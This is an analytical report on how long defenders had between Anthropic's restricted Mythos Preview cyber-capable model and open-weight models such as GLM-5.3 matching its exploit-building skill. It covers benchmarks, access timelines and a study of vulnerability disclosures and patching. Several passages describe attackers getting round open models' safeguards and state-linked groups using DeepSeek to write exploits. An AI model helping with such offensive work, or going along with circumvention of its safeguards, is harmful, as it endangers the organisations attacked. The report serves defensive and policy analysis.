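News of the model also got out before the launch. Mosk dates a leak to March and writes that attackers had no access to the model, so the leak presumably involved information about the model and not its weights. By 6 April, AI Directory's *ai models making cyberattacks faster and driving ai defenses* had reported that Anthropic had told government officials about an unreleased model called "Mythos" with unusually strong hacking skills. AI Directory is a minor site and weak evidence of what Anthropic said in private, but its readers knew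 the model's name and reputation at least a day before the launch.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access at launch to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but didn't name them. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to hold the model back from general release.

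### Has an open-weight model matched it?

By November 2026, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on every published test. GLM-5.3 had come close at one important skill, turning software flaws into working attacks.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Open result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, full attacks in ten attempts | 3, later 6 | Kimi K3: 1 | July |
| ExploitBench score | 57% | Kimi K3: 32% | July |
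| Anthropic's exploit test, successes in 410 attempts | 56 | GLM-5.3: 50 | September |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited | 157 | GLM-5.3: 130 | By November |

The closest result comes from Anthropic's own test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives success rates of 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos Preview, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* gives the counts. The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about three percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's. Anthropic has an interest in either result, since it gains if people fear open models and also if they think its own model is far ahead.

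ExploitGym is an academic benchmark built from 898 real flaws. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) gives public results for two open models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks, and GLM-5.3, released about ten weeks later, solved 130. If the conditions were similar, GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.5 and reached 83% of Mythos Preview's total, up from 25% for GLM-5.2.

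*DoGNAVY-Exploit* also describes software designed for exploitation, which runs several agents in parallel. With it, GLM-5.3 solved 157 of the 485 tasks it was tested on. Even if GLM-5.3 had failed every untested task, it would have matched Mythos Preview's total. The comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview, which might also do better with specialised software. But attackers care more about whether an attack works than about whether the model or the software made it work.

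Wired reported on a study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Vals built two simulated corporate environments. In one, a model had to break into a company through its public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

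An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* quotes a Vals researcher saying that open models are beginning to catch up with the best restricted ones. But the reported results compare DeepSeek only with OpenAI's model, so they don't show that DeepSeek has matched Mythos Preview.

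Another comparison, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on one benchmark of multi-step security work. The best open and closed models performed equally well, and the open models did better once the researchers relaxed a limit on how many turns a model could take. An open model can match closed models at this work and still be worse at building exploits, as Kimi K3 was.

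Broader measures differ on how far GLM-5.3 lagged. Barry puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, put the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times. That gap goes back to April, so if NIST counted Mythos Preview among the leading systems, GLM-5.3 was roughly level with it.

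Some people argue that attackers already had what they needed. A Lawfare column says that open models had become extremely useful for many offensive tasks. It cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, released in January, was competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that secrecy matters more to attackers than a small difference in skill. Anyone who attacks through a hosted model risks exposing their methods and targets to its developer, and GLM-5.2 removed that risk.

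These disagreements leave three plausible end dates for the lag. The first is 16 June, if attackers mainly want a capable model that nobody can monitor. The second is 28 August, if they need to build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, and this seems the most reasonable single choice. The third is 9 November, a cautious date for near-parity with restricted models in simulated break-ins, although the DeepSeek model must have existed before Wired wrote about it. By Barry's measure, the lag had not ended when GLM-5.3 came out.

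### Who knew, and who could use the model

In the next table, the main figure is the number of days until 28 August, and the range in brackets runs from 16 June to 9 November.

| Defender | Knew by | Window from then | First use | Window from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 17 March | 164 (91 to 237) | 17 March | 164 (91 to 237) |
| Government officials | 6 April | 144 (71 to 217) | Before 7 April, for official testers | More than 143 (70 to 216) |
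| IBM | 7 April | 143 (70 to 216) | 19 May | 101 (28 to 174) |
| About 150 added organisations | 7 April | 143 (70 to 216) | 2 June | 87 (14 to 160) |
| Independent researchers | 7 April | 143 (70 to 216) | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 80 (7 to 153) |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 7 April | 143 (70 to 216) | When an open equivalent arrives | 0 |
| Small organisations | 7 April at the earliest | At most 143 (70 to 216) | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 80 (7 to 153) |

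Many defenders learned of the capability on the same day, but some could use it months before others. For a firm that wants to search its own code with the model, the date it first gets to use the model matters more than the date it learned of the capability. A firm whose first step is to shorten its patching cycle or replace old servers can begin when it hears the news.

Independent researchers had weaker substitutes while they waited. They could use GPT-5.5 from 23 April, but it scored 41% on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57%, and OpenAI limited how much the public version would help with high-risk hacking tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic offered less restricted versions of their public models only to security professionals they had vetted. Fable 5 also had safeguards, which may have blocked some of the researchers' tests.

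Anthropic's terms excluded firms in China and Russia before Mythos Preview existed. These firms could use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others, but they could only get an open equivalent of Mythos Preview on the same day as attackers. They also make software and equipment that people use in other countries, so their customers shared the disadvantage.

A small organisation, such as a dental practice, may have heard about Mythos Preview on 7 April without learning anything it could act on. The announcement concerned operating systems and browsers, which the practice uses but can't repair, so it couldn't act until a vendor shipped a fix.

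### How much of the lag had gone

With 24 February as the start of the lag, a defender who waited for each starting point had used up the following share of it:

| Starting point | Date | If the lag ended 16 June | 28 August | 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 24 February | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public announcement | 7 April | 38% | 23% | 16% |
| AISI's first results | 13 April | 43% | 26% | 19% |
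| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 94% | 57% | 41% |
| Epoch AI's check | 11 June | 96% | 58% | 41% |
| Confirmed criminal use of a Mythos-class model | After 10 September | Over 177% | Over 107% | Over 77% |

The last row uses the date of Anthropic's September threat report, 198 days after internal use began, because the report included no such case.

The percentages depend heavily on when the lag ended. A defender who waited for Epoch AI had five days left if it ended in June, or five months if it ended in November, and five months is about what the invented hospital group needs. The disputed end date matters much less for defenders who acted on the announcement or on AISI's results, the two earliest public starting points. Waiting for AISI's results took only six days longer and gave defenders independent evidence.

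All these windows apply only if attackers had to wait for open weights. Attackers who could get round GPT-5.5's safeguards had a model with similar abilities to the early version of Mythos Preview on 23 April. A defender who learned of the capability from the announcement had 16 days before that date, and 72% of the lag had passed by the time of the announcement.

### How governments responded

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a general warning on 30 March, eight days before the launch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the warning's evidence. In 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, and a full attempt cost about £65. The centre added that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. A security manager who read this had good reason to expect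 something like Mythos Preview, but not to expect it within days.

Financial officials moved quickly after the announcement. Mosk cites a Reuters report from 13 April that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. Three days later, Reuters reported that the Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system. The Bank's governor said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". JPMorganChase was a launch partner, so it may already have done several weeks of work when other banks' chief executives heard the warning.

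In June, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

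The directive could lengthen the time people needed to respond to the capability, though it didn't change when anyone learned of it. A British firm that had planned to search its code with one of these models had to find another model or go back to slower methods. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They also want continued spending on basic security.

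### What the partners did with their head start

Mosk's study is the best evidence on whether early access helped. It uses public records of software flaws, which normally receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number when a vendor or researcher discloses them. Mosk compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from access. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

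The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the growth at the Chinese firms over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the groups, such as the Glasswing firms' much greater size. The estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown by the same proportion in both groups without Mythos Preview. Mosk found no significant difference in the groups' trends before the partners got access, and no effect when he tested a fictitious launch one year earlier.

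The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of the 29 they disclosed before the launch. The increase was even larger for the most severe flaws. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the firms were finding new flaws and not just releasing old reports. But reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, so the model can't have found all the flaws.

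Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. They are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40%, and the evidence for it was weaker. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June, so it leaves out the months when the effect seems to have been largest.

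Researchers outside the firms, many of whom earn bug bounties that vendors pay for each valid report, changed where they looked for flaws. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. Their shift may have helped vendors without access to Mythos Preview, although part of the decline at the Glasswing firms could reflect a trend that began before the launch.

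The results on attacks are less certain. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because the estimate relies on only 13 firms and exploitation is rare.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. If 13 firms together disclose 377 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of those within three months, the share is 1.7%. If the firms then disclose 470 more flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%. Something like this seems to have happened. The extra disclosures didn't lead to a detectable rise in attacks, but the study can't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

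It may also be too early to see the main benefit. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used between April and September, so the flaws that Mythos Preview helped remove in the summer would mostly have mattered later. The Glasswing firms have only about four flaws a month that attackers exploit before disclosure, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months.

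### From a finding to an installed patch

In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and another, which gives more weight to the largest firms, implies about 800. At those rates, publishing 10,000 flaws would take one to two years. The comparison is rough, because some findings may be in other organisations' software and Mosk's totals include less serious flaws. Still, vendors seem to have been finding flaws much faster than they could deal with them.

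For flaws that did become public, Mosk found no sign that vendors had slowed. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when a fix is ready. Before the launch, Glasswing vendors typically took about 109 days to fix a reported flaw, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to pass fixes on to their users.

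If a vendor needs 109 days from learning of the capability to shipping a fix, its customers have the following time to install it before attackers get an open equivalent:

| Vendor starts | Fix ready | Days left before 28 August | Range from 16 June to 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 4 July | 55 | −18 to 128 |
| 7 April | 25 July | 34 | −39 to 107 |
| 2 June | 19 September | −22 | −95 to 51 |

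If the lag ended in August, a launch partner's customers therefore had nearly eight weeks, while customers of a vendor that joined in June would have received the fix three weeks too late. Real vendors fix many flaws at once and finish some much sooner than others. They also have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so 109 days may be too short to do both.

The least certain part of the calculation is how long customers take to install fixes. Mosk cites research by Raviv Murciano-Goroff, Ran Zhuo and Shane Greenstein as evidence that many American organisations are slow to install them. That research used 18 years of data, but Mosk's own study doesn't cover this stage. A hospital that installs updates every quarter would have missed the August date even for most of the early fixes.

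Attackers can also use open models in the gap between a fix and its delivery. Mozilla publishes the corrected code for Firefox before it sends users the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed a single click from the victim. Users could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because the update hadn't reached them yet. Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

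### "Black October"

In the second half of October 2026, vendors and researchers disclosed many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. People online began calling the month "Black October" and describing it as the moment AI's risks to computer security became real. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were strained.

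The disclosures are well established, but a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Flaws that defenders find also become public, often after the vendor has had about 90 days to prepare a fix. A flaw that a Glasswing partner found in mid-July and reported to another vendor could therefore have become public in mid-October. Some of the surge may have been flaws that defenders found over the summer, although nobody has published a count of who found the flaws.

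There is less evidence about exploitation. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions a rise in reported hacks and a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which stopped withdrawals on suspicion of a very large theft. He points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of such thefts, so it is a poor guide to whether AI has made hacking worse. He doesn't connect the Binance incident to any of October's newly disclosed flaws.

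No published evidence shows that attackers used open-weight models in these incidents. The timing is consistent with their use, since GLM-5.3's weights had been available for about eight weeks, but it is equally consistent with the defenders' disclosure schedule.

Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed in the month after its release. By 30 October, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and he wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment. His argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview, which Barry's index contradicts. One quiet month is also weak evidence, because investigators can take two months to publish their findings on an attack and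 may never learn which model the attacker used.

There is better evidence that attackers use open models in general. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs from Chinese state-linked groups that use DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it to map a company's internet domains.

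TeamT5 says these groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other things may have changed over the same period. It had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for the groups to run. They chose DeepSeek because it was cheap and easy to adapt and had weak safeguards, even though more capable Chinese models were available.
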